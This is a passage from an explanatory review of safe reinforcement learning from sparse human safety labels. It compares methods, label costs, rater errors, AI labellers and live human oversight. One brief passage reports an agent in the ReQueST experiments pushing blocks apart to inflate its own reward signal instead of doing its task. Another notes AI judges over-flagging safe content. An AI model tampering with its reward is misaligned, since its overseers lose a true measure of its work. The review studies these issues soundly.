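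The labelled segments must also include every possible combination of state and action, because $p^*$ is zero divided by zero for any combination they leave out. No finite set of segments can do this when states and actions are continuous, so the network has to generalise, and it may do so wrongly. The novelty rule adds to the problem because it depends only on states. If the agent tries a new and dangerous action in a familiar state, the oracle may never see it unless the action leads to an unfamiliar state. Chirra and colleagues tried counting new actions as well, but performance got worse.

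### RLSF's results

The researchers tested RLSF on 11 simulated control tasks and compared it with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that is given the true costs and penalises them more heavily whenever they exceed the limit. On seven tasks, RLSF reached about 80 per cent of the performance of PPO-Lagrangian's best run. It also did better overall than two methods that imitate good episodes and avoid bad ones, even though they received feedback on every episode.

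RLSF's safety was good but imperfect. In the Point Circle task, the robot had to circle a point without crossing two boundaries, and no violations were allowed. RLSF broke this rule on 1.9 per cent of steps, about nine or ten steps in each 500-step episode, compared with 0.4 per cent for the best run of PPO-Lagrangian. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because training can end with a policy that is unsafe even under the learned costs. In four harder tasks with obstacles, each collision counted as 1 towards a limit of 35 or 40 per episode, so a policy could cause dozens of collisions and still count as safe.

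Those four tasks also show where whole-episode labels fail. The robot touches small obstacles so briefly that a label on a long segment gives too little indication of where the fault lies. Chirra and colleagues therefore went back to labelling every step. They did the same in three driving scenarios (a blocked road, a lane change and overtaking into oncoming traffic), because an untrained driver was so unsafe that nearly every long segment would have been labelled "unsafe". The difference in the number of labels is enormous:

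| Task | Episodes shown | Labels per episode | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 1 | 890 |
| Walking robot | 4,170 | 1 | 4,170 |
| Blocked road | 6,242 | Up to 100 | Up to 624,000 |
| Point Goal (obstacles) | 7,892 | 1,000 | 7.9 million |

Supplying 7.9 million labels by hand would be impractical, taking about 2,200 hours at one second each. In these experiments, a script supplied them without error by reading the true costs. On the driving tasks, RLSF was about as safe as PPO-Lagrangian and far safer than an agent that ignored costs. Because the labels were plentiful, perfect and given for single steps, this result provides little evidence about whether RLSF could learn to drive from one human verdict per journey.

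One experiment suggests that labels collected for one robot can be reused to train another. The researchers trained a network on a simple robot's labelled episodes, leaving out information about the robot's own body, and then used the network to train a more complex robot on the same task with no new labels. In the circle task, the second robot broke the rule on 0.18 per cent of steps, compared with 0.63 per cent for one trained on the true costs, but it earned about a quarter less reward.

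### Tracing a stop back to its causes

A supervisor who halts a robot at the first violation shows when the harm occurred, but the decisive mistake may have come earlier, as with the car 50 metres from the wall. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) spread the blame for a stop over the steps before it.

RCI trains a network on recorded episodes to predict, from the part of the episode seen so far, whether it will end in a stop. Each step's cost is the rise in the prediction. Suppose the predictions for a four-step episode are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the episode ends in a stop. The step costs are 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.3, and RCI adds the missing 0.1 to the last one so that the total is 1. Because each episode's total stays the same, the same policies meet the limit however poor the predictions are, as long as later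 costs count as much as earlier ones.

In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, RCI cut violations to roughly a fifth. It was also less sensitive to errors than the alternatives when the researchers moved the stop by up to 15 steps or reversed the labels of 20 per cent of episodes. But Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that RCI finds statistical associations, not causes. It can identify a risky situation without identifying the action that created it. If a robot often brakes just before a collision, RCI could assign some of the blame to braking.

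### TraCeS and the unknown limit

RLSF must be given the limit on total cost, but people who call an episode unsafe may not be able to say how many minor faults they would have tolerated. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) assumes that the oracle labels an episode unsafe when its total cost exceeds a limit that the agent isn't given.

One option is to estimate the limit and the costs together. The labels alone can't determine them, however, because raising the estimated limit and the estimated cost of every episode by the same amount leaves all the predictions unchanged. Low and Kumar's algorithm, TraCeS, avoids both quantities by tracking how the estimated probability of safety changes during the episode. The factor for step $t$ is

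$$q_t = \frac{P(\text{episode safe up to step } t)}{P(\text{episode safe up to step } t-1)}$$

For the first step, the denominator is 1. The product of all the factors is the probability that the whole episode is safe, because the intermediate terms cancel. If the probability stays at 0.98 for 300 steps and then drops to 0.49, the factor for step 301 is 0.5, so the method attributes an unsafe label mostly to that step.

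These factors depend on what has already happened in the episode, unlike RLSF's verdicts. If the oracle allows 25 small bumps, the tenth barely matters but the twenty-sixth makes the episode unsafe. The network therefore keeps a running summary of the episode, which it also passes to the policy. The method assumes that later good behaviour cannot make an unsafe episode safe.

The agent then maximises reward while aiming for at least 90 per cent of its episodes to be safe. To make this easier to optimise, Low and Kumar use logarithms and require

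$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log q_t\right] \ge \log 0.9$$

A policy that meets this condition also meets the 90 per cent target, provided the estimated probabilities are right. But the algorithm discounts later steps, and because every logarithm is zero or negative, this weakens the condition so that it no longer guarantees the target. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a drop in safety at step 500 has less than 1 per cent of the weight of the same drop at the start.

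TraCeS nevertheless kept the average cost below the hidden limit of 25 on all 12 simulated tasks, with rewards close to those of PPO-Lagrangian on most of them. The margin was thin on some tasks. A simulated ball, for example, averaged 24.7, so many individual episodes could have exceeded 25. The network mostly attributed the violation to the few steps just after the total cost crossed the limit, so its timing was roughly right but slightly late.

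Low and Kumar also ran RLSF on the eight tasks its code supported, giving it the cost limit. It was often more cautious than TraCeS. On one circle task its average cost was 1.6, compared with 16.2 for TraCeS, as expected from a method that overestimates danger. On another, however, RLSF averaged 33.8, well above the limit, and its results varied widely between runs. TraCeS used fewer labelled episodes on six of the eight tasks. A script again supplied all the labels, and both methods first trained on recorded data.

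### Adding comparisons to labels

Some methods combine labels with preferences between segments. The learned costs can then be too low, which makes unsafe behaviour look safe. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that a preference gives the order of two episodes but not how far apart they are. Suppose nine episodes cost 10 each and a tenth costs 400, because one collision led to many more. The average is 49, above a limit of 25. A model that ranks the tenth episode last but estimates its cost at 40 gets every comparison right, yet its estimated average is 13, below the limit.

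Li and colleagues reduce this error by pushing the estimated cost of unsafe episodes some distance above the limit instead of just over it. They prove that this makes high estimated costs more common, but the proof doesn't show that the estimates will match the true costs. The designer still has to choose the distance.

PRESA, an algorithm by Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, does without a cost model. It learns a policy directly from recorded segments with two kinds of feedback: preferences about how well the agent did its task, and a safe-or-unsafe label for each segment. The algorithm first trains a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to imitate the recordings. It then scores a segment $\sigma$ by how much more likely the new policy $\pi$ is than the reference policy to take the same actions:

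$$\psi(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $\beta$ sets the scale. PRESA turns the gap between this score and the average score into a probability that the segment is safe. It fits the policy to the preferences while requiring these probabilities to agree with the safety labels to a set degree, such as 95 per cent on average. This makes the policy more likely to repeat behaviour from safe segments and less likely to repeat behaviour from unsafe ones. PRESA doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, because an "unsafe" label counts against every action in the segment.

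PRESA stayed within the cost limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks with scripted feedback. Imitating only the recorded episodes whose true cost was within the limit also succeeded on 31. That method requires knowing whether each full episode was within the limit, whereas PRESA used labels and preferences for 10,000 pairs of segments.

PRESA is also one of the few methods of this kind tested with real people. Human labellers judged recordings of simulated driving at an intersection and in a U-turn. To stop one judgement from influencing another, they gave the preferences and safety labels in separate sessions. Human evaluators then watched drives by the trained policies without knowing which method had produced them:

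| Method | Safe at the intersection | Safe in the U-turn |
|---|---|---|
| PRESA | 87% | 83% |
| One overall preference covering task and safety | 80% | 73% |
| Separate models of reward and cost | 70% | 55% |

The researchers tested ten drives from each of three training runs, so PRESA's lead over the overall preference is two or three drives per task and could be due to chance. Even with PRESA, about one drive in seven was unsafe.

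In separate tests with scripted feedback, Gong and colleagues reversed some safety labels at random. PRESA broke the cost limit on one of four tasks when 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, and on a second task when 30 per cent were wrong. It stayed within the limit on the other two tasks at every error rate tested.

They also prove that, with enough recordings, PRESA will agree with the safety labels about as well on new segments as on those it trained on. They conclude that a policy that looks safe on the recordings will probably stay safe in use. This goes further than the proof, which covers only new segments from the same source as the training segments. The trained policy may take the agent into situations that the recordings don't contain.

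### Certifying the recordings

Another approach is to keep only whole episodes that look safe, rather than blame individual steps. Haroon and Fleming give an example of why this can work better. Suppose 20 per cent of recorded runs are safe throughout, and in the rest each action is safe 70 per cent of the time. Then 76 per cent of the actions at each step are safe. A policy that copies these frequencies step by step completes ten steps safely only about 6 per cent of the time ($0.76^{10}$). A policy that imitates only the fully safe runs is always safe in this example.

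Certified Safety Curation first trains a network on comparisons showing which of two short clips is safer. The network scores every recorded run, and the method selects the runs that score above a threshold. An oracle then labels 200 runs drawn at random from the whole collection, with each label showing only whether the run exceeded its cost limit. Finally, the agent learns to imitate the selected runs.

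The method uses the labels to test its selection of runs. It begins with the top 15 per cent of runs, which will include about 30 of the 200 labelled ones. It can certify this selection only if at most four of those 30 are unsafe. If more than a quarter of the selection were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe runs among the 30 would be below 10 per cent. If the selection passes, the method tries progressively larger selections and keeps the last one that passes. If the first selection fails, the method issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious selection.

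The certificate states that at most 25 per cent of the selected runs are unsafe. Each use of the method has at most a 10 per cent chance of producing a false certificate, but the share of issued certificates that are false can be much higher. For a simulated four-legged robot, the method issued certificates in less than 1 per cent of repeated trials, and all of those certificates were false. A certificate therefore means little for a task on which the method nearly always refuses to issue one.

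The certificate applies to the training data, not to the policy. In the main experiment, 12 of 15 policies stayed within their cost limits, but only four had been trained on a certified selection. For a swimming robot, only 14.5 per cent of the selected runs were unsafe, well below the 25 per cent allowed, although the method had not certified them. But the resulting policy had an average cost of 58.9 against a limit of 20. Even when Haroon and Fleming trained policies only on runs known to be within the limit, the policies for three of 20 tasks exceeded it. Small mistakes in imitation can push a policy over the limit if the runs it copies are already close to it.

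A certified selection can still be useful to other learning methods. On two navigation tasks, a method that used the true cost of every step exceeded the limit by nearly 50 per cent when it learned from all the recordings. All 36 runs stayed within the limit when it learned from certified selections on four tasks, including those two. The comparisons and labels again came from the benchmark's cost function, not from people.

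### How the guarantees differ from SABRE's

| Method | Learns from | What its theory establishes, if its assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|
| SABRE | New trials | Every action is safe, during training and afterwards |
| RLSF | New trials | The final policy's average cost is within the limit if its learned cost is |
| TraCeS | Recordings and new trials | No firm limit on harm once it discounts later steps |
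| RCI | Recordings | Spreading the blame doesn't change which policies meet the limit |
| PRESA | Recordings | Agreement with the labels carries over to similar recordings |
| Certified Safety Curation | Recordings | Few of the selected recordings are unsafe |

Of these methods, only SABRE guarantees that every action will be safe. RLSF's result comes closest, but it limits only the average cost.

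RLSF and TraCeS also commit unsafe actions while they learn. SABRE could not stay safe and also learn from whole-episode labels, because it takes only actions it already knows to be safe and could therefore predict that every label would be "safe". To learn from episode labels without taking risks, an agent would have to ask for labels on hypothetical episodes that it had not carried out.

A policy trained only on recordings still has to be tested for safety. Haroon and Fleming ran their policies in the simulator and labelled each episode. They estimated a 22 per cent chance that an episode would exceed its limit, compared with 63 per cent for policies that imitated all the recordings. Outside a simulator, this kind of test would expose people to the policy before anyone knew how often it failed.

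## The cost and the errors of expert labels

In most of the experiments described so far, a script supplied the labels for free and without mistakes, but people have to be paid and sometimes answer wrongly. The usual way to reduce their errors is to ask several people the same question, which multiplies the cost.

### What labels cost

A rough formula for the cost of a set of labels is

$$C = Q \times \frac{m}{60} \times w \times k$$

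Here $Q$ is the number of queries, $m$ the minutes each one takes, $w$ the hourly pay and $k$ the number of raters who answer each query. The formula leaves out recruitment, training, software and checking.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid six crowdworkers £9 an hour (about $12) to judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. In the main round, the workers gave 6,650 labels in 18 paid hours, or one about every 10 seconds. Each label took 24 seconds in the qualification test, when the task was new to them. The recruitment platform also charged a fee equal to a third of the wages.

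Those comments were typically about 14 words long. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people took one to two hours per 100 examples, or 36 to 72 seconds each, to decide whether "they" meant one person or several. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples.

Specialists may need longer still if they have to read a patient's record or watch a manoeuvre before answering. The budget below assumes a specialist takes two minutes per query and earns $150 an hour. The crowdworker figures come from the main round of the TikTok study.

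| | Crowdworkers | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Time per query | 10 seconds | 2 minutes (assumed) |
| Hourly pay | $12 | $150 (assumed) |
| Raters per query | 3 | 3 |
| Total working time | 83 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Total pay | $1,000 | $150,000 |

The specialists cost 150 times as much, because each query takes 12 times as long and each hour costs 12.5 times as much. Finding enough of their time may be harder than finding the money. Three clinicians who could each spare four hours a week would need about 19 months to finish. SABRE would be idle for most of that time, since it can't begin its next iteration until the labels arrive.

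The number of queries affects the cost even more. The small test of SABRE by Bennett and colleagues needed about 70 labels, which one specialist could supply in under two and a half hours for $350. The 7.9 million labels that a script gave RLSF in the Point Goal task would cost nearly $40 million at the same rates. A designer can save some time by asking about several actions in the same state together, because the expert then studies the situation only once.

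### What ReQueST needed from people

Few studies measure both the human work that a safe learning method needs and the mistakes people make while doing it. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, did both in a project led by researchers at DeepMind. They tested ReQueST, a method that asks people to judge imagined behaviour, so that nobody has to carry out a dangerous action to get it labelled. It works in five steps:

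1. Contractors explore the environment while trying to avoid danger.
2. A neural network learns from their recordings to predict the camera images that would follow a series of actions. It then serves as a simulator.
3. The network produces videos of imagined runs, some of them dangerous. A contractor rates these, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings.
4. ReQueST searches for imagined runs that the reward model scores very high or very low. A contractor rates these too, which exposes the model's mistakes.
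5. In the actual environment, the agent imagines 128 possible runs of 100 steps each. It takes the first 50 actions of the best one and then plans again.

The environment was a computer-generated 3D arena with three apples to eat, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the agent could fall off the edge, and in the other it had to avoid touching two red blocks. The distance between the blocks determined the reward signal, so an agent that moved them would tamper with its own reward.

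The human work was as follows:

| Task | People | Output | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring safely | 20 | 15,000 runs | 160 hours |
| Rating random imagined runs | 1 | 500 ratings | 8 hours |
| Rating selected imagined runs | 1 | 200 ratings | 2 hours |

At $12 an hour, all 170 hours would cost about $2,000. Feedback took 6 per cent of the time, and most of the rest went on exploration, which the cost formula for labels does not cover. The recorded runs lasted at most about 15 seconds each and 63 hours in total, so the contractors were paid for far more time than the runs lasted.

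The feedback may also have taken longer than the table suggests. Ten hours for 700 ratings is 51 seconds each, but Rahtz and colleagues also report about 90 seconds per rating, which would total 17.5 hours. However, the agent's performance stopped improving after roughly 250 ratings.

#### Fewer accidents, mostly caused by people

In the arena with the cliff edge, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than R2D2, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. Even at its best, R2D2 fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. The penalty for each fall was 1, and R2D2 failed to learn the task when the researchers tried penalties of 5 and 10.

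All of ReQueST's falls during training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. The researchers had told the contractors to be careful but had not tried very hard to prevent accidents. They suggest that rewarding care could bring the number of falls close to zero. In a real workplace, those mistakes could injure someone. A method that moves the risk from the agent to a human explorer is safer only if people can do the task safely.

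The agent did not need examples of accidents in its training. When the researchers removed every unsafe run from the recordings and repeated the training with new ratings, the agent's safety in use did not change significantly. The training still depended on people recognising when danger was near, and Rahtz and colleagues point out that some tasks give no such warning. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper.

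ReQueST gave up some reward for safety. It ate two of the three apples on average, while R2D2 ate all three and a random agent ate one. In the task with red blocks, R2D2 learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward signal high, and barely attempted the task itself. ReQueST was the only agent that could do the task, though it touched the blocks more often in the smaller arenas, where they were harder to avoid.

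#### Sketches and sparse labels

The contractors gave their ratings as *reward sketches*. While watching a 50-step clip, they drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum near danger.

The researchers compared sketches with sparse labels, which marked each moment "good", "unsafe" or "neutral". An agent trained on sparse labels ate barely one apple per episode. Only about 10 of the 500 random runs included eating an apple, so the reward model had very few "good" examples to learn from. A sketch gave the reward model useful information even when the agent only moved towards an apple.

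This result is weak evidence against binary safety labels, because the safety part of each sketch was binary too. The sketching instructions required contractors to treat danger as all or nothing, with no values between zero and the minimum. The extra detail in the sketches described only progress towards the apples.

Some contractors stood idle or walked in straight lines instead of exploring. To find faulty sketches, the researchers trained a small model and looked at the sketches it fitted worst. They corrected these, retrained the model and repeated the process until they found no more problems. Even then, the reward model's accuracy on held-out sketches was a poor predictor of how well the agent would behave. The researchers chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual environment, which they acknowledge would not be possible for a real-world task.

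### What one wrong label does

The effect of a wrong label depends on its direction. In the drug example, where the true limit is 65 units, a doctor who wrongly calls 70 safe lets the agent give overdoses of 66 to 70 units. If the doctor wrongly calls 50 unsafe, the agent stays below 50, and the patient gets less relief than possible but no overdose.

A false "unsafe" is harmless here only because the rules are simple cut-offs. Suppose the drug is also dangerous at low doses, and every candidate rule allows a window exactly 40 units wide. The true window runs from 25 to 65. The doctor correctly calls 45 safe but wrongly calls 60 unsafe. Every window consistent with both labels must end below 60 and therefore start below 20. The doctor's overcautious label thus leads the agent to conclude that a dose of 20 is safe, although this patient needs at least 25.

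Wrong labels can also contradict correct ones. If the doctor labels 70 safe and 68 unsafe in the same batch, no cut-off fits both answers and the version space is empty. SABRE allows any policy that is safe under every remaining rule, so when no rules remain, it allows every policy, including dangerous ones. A program therefore has to check for contradictions and return to the fallback policy if it finds one.

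A contradiction at least reveals the mistake. An agent that asks one question at a time, and only when the remaining rules give different answers, will never find a contradiction because it skips every question whose answer it can deduce. Once it has recorded 70 as safe, for example, all the remaining rules classify 68 as safe too, so it doesn't ask about 68, even though the answer could expose an error. A designer could use part of the budget to ask such questions as a check.

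Errors are likely even in a small set of labels. If an expert answers 5 per cent of queries wrongly, the chance of at least one error in 70 labels is $1 - 0.95^{70}$, or about 97 per cent. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the expert could make at most about one error in 7,000 answers.

Many recent methods still assume perfect labels. Li and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method. Haroon and Fleming used error-free labels so that mistakes by labellers would not affect their comparison. With real labellers, a single mistaken "safe" label could be enough for a selection to receive a certificate that the data don't support. Researchers including Low, Gong and Kumar have also tested their method, TraCeS, with noisy or inconsistent labels.

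### Reducing errors by asking again

If three raters each make independent errors 5 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

This cuts the error rate to about a seventh for three times the cost. It is more efficient to accept an action only if all three raters call it safe, since a false "safe" is usually the more dangerous error, or to keep asking until one answer is ahead by a set number of votes. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, calculate how many answers the second method takes on average.

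| Decision rule | Answers per query | Unsafe action accepted | Safe action rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three must say "safe" | Up to 3 | 0.013% | 14% |
| Majority of nine | 9 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| First answer to lead by three votes | 3.3 on average | 0.015% | 0.015% |

Across 70 labels, the last rule reduces the chance of any error to about 1 per cent. A fixed majority vote would need nine raters to meet that target, because seven fall just short. In the specialist budget above, using nine raters per query would raise the cost from $150,000 to $450,000, while the last rule would raise it to only about $167,000. Requiring all three raters to agree would cost no more than the original budget, but the agent would lose about one in seven of the safe actions it asked about.

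The agent can save more by not settling each query before moving on. Suppose it is searching for a dose limit among $n$ possible values, each answer is wrong with probability $p$, and the agent accepts a probability $\delta$ of finding the wrong limit. Gu and Xu prove that, for large $n$, the best possible number of queries is about

$$(1-\delta)\frac{\log_2 n}{I(p)} + \frac{2\log_2(1/\delta)}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

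Here $I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the information in one answer, in bits. A perfect answer carries one bit, while an answer with a 5 per cent chance of error carries about 0.71. The first term covers the answers needed to find the limit, and the second covers the extra answers needed to be sure of it.

With 64 possible limits and no errors, repeated halving takes six queries. With a 1 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 12 queries for 5 per cent errors and about 32 for 20 per cent errors. These numbers are rough because the formula is exact only as $n$ becomes very large.

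The calculation assumes that errors are independent across repetitions, but a doctor who misunderstands a drug interaction will give the same wrong answer every time. Gu and Xu mention a related problem in which comparisons can be wrong and a program may compare each pair of items only once. No method can then reliably sort the whole list.

### Learning rules that tolerate errors

Labels can also conflict with every candidate rule because the true rule isn't among the candidates or because some cases are harder to judge than others. *Agnostic* active learning allows for both. The learner discards a rule only when it makes clearly more mistakes than the best rule, so the true rule, or the closest approximation to it, can survive a few wrong labels.

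This tolerance can require many more labels. According to *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010), the number of labels needed in the worst case must include a term proportional to the number of examples times the best rule's error rate. In the drug example with random doses and a perfect doctor, CAL needed about 18 labels for the first 10,000 doses. If even the best rule disagreed with 5 per cent of the labels, this term alone would be on the order of 500 labels.

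Choosing queries is still worthwhile, because it reduces the main term in the number of labels for every class of rules, as Hanneke proves in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*. The reduction is greatest when the best rule makes few errors. Hanneke's result also removes a factor, such as the disagreement coefficient, that multiplied the main term in earlier general results and can be enormous for isolated hazards.

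But agnostic learning guarantees only a low error rate, which is weaker than SABRE's guarantee that every action will be safe. Even at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, which might be excellent for sorting photographs, the risk would add up over the cleaning robot's 1,200 actions.

### When raters share a blind spot

Majority votes work only if raters make different mistakes. Suppose a cord is hidden behind a chair leg in 2 per cent of the cleaning robot's images, so every rater wrongly calls the move safe. Independent mistakes bring each rater's error rate to 5 per cent. A majority of three is then wrong about 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent if all their mistakes were independent. Adding more raters could not reduce the rate below 2 per cent, so a second camera angle would help more.

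Raters can also disagree because they apply different standards. In the study by Hakimi and colleagues, agreement among the crowdworkers was only 0.43 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Pairs of raters agreed on more than 90 per cent of comments about clear-cut topics but on only 56 to 69 per cent of those about contested topics.

Hakimi and colleagues raised agreement by splitting one question into two. In a pilot, they asked for a single overall judgement, and agreement was only 0.175 on a similar scale. They replaced it with two yes-or-no questions, which asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed those groups negatively. A robot's designer could likewise ask whether there is a cord in the robot's path and then whether the robot would touch it. Splitting the question gives more consistent labels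 but doubles the number of answers.

The choice of raters can change which items count as unsafe. Safety evaluations often use only three to five raters per item, according to *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which simulated such evaluations of AI-generated images with different groups of raters. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 images as biased that the other raters would probably have passed as safe. White raters missed 17 images that non-white raters flagged. Adding more raters from the same group would make the result more stable but would not reveal what that group tends to miss.

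Training raters to follow the same guidelines can make them more consistent, but it has a similar limitation, since they may all miss a danger that the guidelines omit. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) compares crowdworkers with expert raters who label images safe or unsafe according to set guidelines.

Experts can also disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found poor agreement among three psychiatrists who rated AI replies to invented mental-health messages, even after a 90-minute training session. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their differences were consistent and reflected different clinical priorities, so averaging their ratings would not recover a correct answer that all three were aiming for.

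When experts have different standards, someone has to decide which one the agent should follow. Treating an action as unsafe if any expert objects is cautious, but it may leave the agent with few actions it can take.

### Rare dangers need many unsafe examples

If only one case in 1,000 is unsafe, a labeller or safety classifier can be right 99.9 per cent of the time and still miss every unsafe case. The important figure is how often it misses unsafe cases, which can be measured only on unsafe cases.

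Suppose a classifier catches all $n$ unsafe cases in a test. If its true miss rate were $q$, it would have had a chance of $(1-q)^n$ of doing so. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that the test leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A perfect score on 30 unsafe cases is consistent with a miss rate as high as about 10 per cent. Showing that the rate is at most 1 per cent takes about 300 unsafe cases with no misses, and showing that it is at most 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000, again with no misses.

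Unsafe cases are expensive to find. If one case in 1,000 is unsafe, a random sample needs about 300,000 cases to include 300 unsafe ones. At the earlier rates, having one specialist label each case would cost $1.5 million. A designer can collect unsafe cases more cheaply by creating them in a simulator or by choosing unusual cases, as RLSF does with its rule for novel episodes. But a low miss rate on those cases doesn't prove a low miss rate on the dangers the agent will meet in use.

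*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm system that can be built from a small number of unsafe cases. A person watches a robot, possibly in simulation, and stops each run when it becomes unsafe. The system records the state at that moment. Later, it raises an alarm when the robot comes within a set distance of any recorded unsafe state. It chooses that distance based on how far each recorded unsafe state is from the nearest other one.

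With $N$ recorded unsafe states, the lowest miss rate this method can guarantee is $1/(N+1)$. That is 3.8 per cent for 25 states, and a guarantee of 0.1 per cent would take 999 states. The rate is lower than $3/n$ because the guarantee is for the average over repeated samples, so a system built from one unlucky sample of 25 may miss more than 3.8 per cent.

The guarantee holds for any number of unsafe states and any way of measuring distance, but a poor measure causes more false alarms. It applies only while the robot uses the policy the person watched, and it assumes that the person's judgement is correct. If the person never notices a type of danger, the system will not learn to warn about it. Feldman and colleagues also used the warnings to switch a small drone to a backup controller, which made the drone safer across 30 test flights.

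### AI models as labellers

AI models can answer the same questions for much less money. In the TikTok study, labels from GPT-5.2 cost about $0.001 per comment at late-2025 prices, compared with $0.083 for human labels. The researchers trained small classifiers on nearly 26,000 comments that GPT-5.2 had labelled for $28, and compared them with classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. Three of the four types of classifier matched the majority judgement of human raters better when trained on the AI labels.

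But the classifiers trained on AI labels made a larger share of their errors with high confidence. They were more than 90 per cent confident in 11 to 30 per cent of their errors, compared with 2 to 14 per cent for classifiers trained on human labels. With labels from another model, Qwen3.5, the range was 21 to 39 per cent. An agent that asks a person for help only when it is unsure won't ask about these confident errors.

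AI labellers can also make the same mistakes as each other. Hakimi and colleagues tried GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 with two settings each. All four versions labelled more comments about border control as hostile than the human raters did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. Taking a majority vote among the models would not have corrected this.

In that case, the models flagged problems too readily. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) found a similar tendency in an AI judge that labelled chatbot responses safe or unsafe. Human annotators considered 11.33 per cent of its "unsafe" responses safe, while one annotator called only 1 of its 76 "safe" responses unsafe. Such a judge could reduce costs if people reviewed only the actions it called safe, because most of its errors would make the agent too cautious. However, with one error in 76, the true rate could still be about 6 per cent, which would be far too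 high for a dangerous machine.

The savings are smaller when people still have to check part of the work. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) estimates that labelling a video with a locally run AI model costs 6.8 per cent as much as human labelling, while commercial models cost 34 to 51 per cent as much. Combining human labellers with the local model reduced total labelling costs by 25 to 79 per cent. The need for human work fell by 27 per cent for one type of content problem and by 85 per cent for another.

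*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* gives no cost for its AI labels, on the grounds that the price a user pays does not reflect the resources the model consumes. Running the same work on a university's computers would have cost more than the researchers spent.

A low price per label also leaves out the cost of testing the labeller. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an AI labeller misses at most 1 per cent of unsafe cases, a designer needs about 300 cases that trustworthy experts have confirmed as unsafe, and the labeller has to catch all of them.

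## Labelling between episodes and intervening in real time

An expert who labels between episodes can replay a recording slowly, compare several actions in the same state or consult a colleague, but cannot prevent anything that happened during the episode. A person who watches the agent live can stop a dangerous action if they are paying attention and react in time.

*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) describes both arrangements for drones. In an earlier project, a person labelled each flight afterwards while watching a slowed-down video, which improved the labels. The person never had direct control of the drone, so the method could not guarantee safety. Goecks and colleagues instead let people override a simulated drone with a joystick at any moment while it learned to land on a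 small platform. After ten demonstrations and ten supervised flights, the drone landed successfully in about 90 per cent of tests, compared with 76 per cent after 20 demonstrations. However, a person had to supervise the drone the whole time.

### How many actions fit into a reaction

If an agent takes $f$ actions a second and a person needs $t$ seconds to notice a danger and press a button, the agent takes another $ft$ actions before it stops. For example, an agent that takes 50 actions a second takes 50 more if the person needs one second to react.

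| Agent | Time per action | Actions during a one-second reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Fast robot arm | 0.02 seconds | 50 |
| The simulated drone | 0.095 seconds | 10 or 11 |
| The cleaning robot | 1 second | 1 |
| A controller that adjusts a drug every five minutes | 300 seconds | Usually none |

The supervisor therefore has to recognise the danger well before the last action that could prevent it. The car at 100 km/h needs about 48 metres to stop and travels another 28 metres during a one-second reaction, so the supervisor has to start reacting to the wall when it is still about 76 metres away.

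The agent could instead wait for approval before every action. If each approval took 0.8 seconds, an agent that normally acts 50 times a second would run 40 times more slowly. Waiting is possible in a game or a simulator, but a moving car cannot pause between actions.

### Four and a half hours of human oversight

Saunders and colleagues tested this kind of approval in 2017 in three slowed-down Atari games. A person allowed or blocked each action the agent proposed. If the person blocked it, the program substituted a safe action and penalized the agent. The program also recorded each state and action with a label showing whether the person had intervened.

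The experiment had three stages:

1. One of the researchers watched every frame of the slowed game for 4.5 hours and blocked catastrophic actions.
2. The researchers paused the game and trained a neural network, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions.
3. The Blocker took over, and the game ran at its usual speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The researchers chose catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, so the overseer only had to move it up. In Space Invaders, the agent could not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it could not lose a life on the first level. Preventing the loss of a point in Pong would have been harder, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

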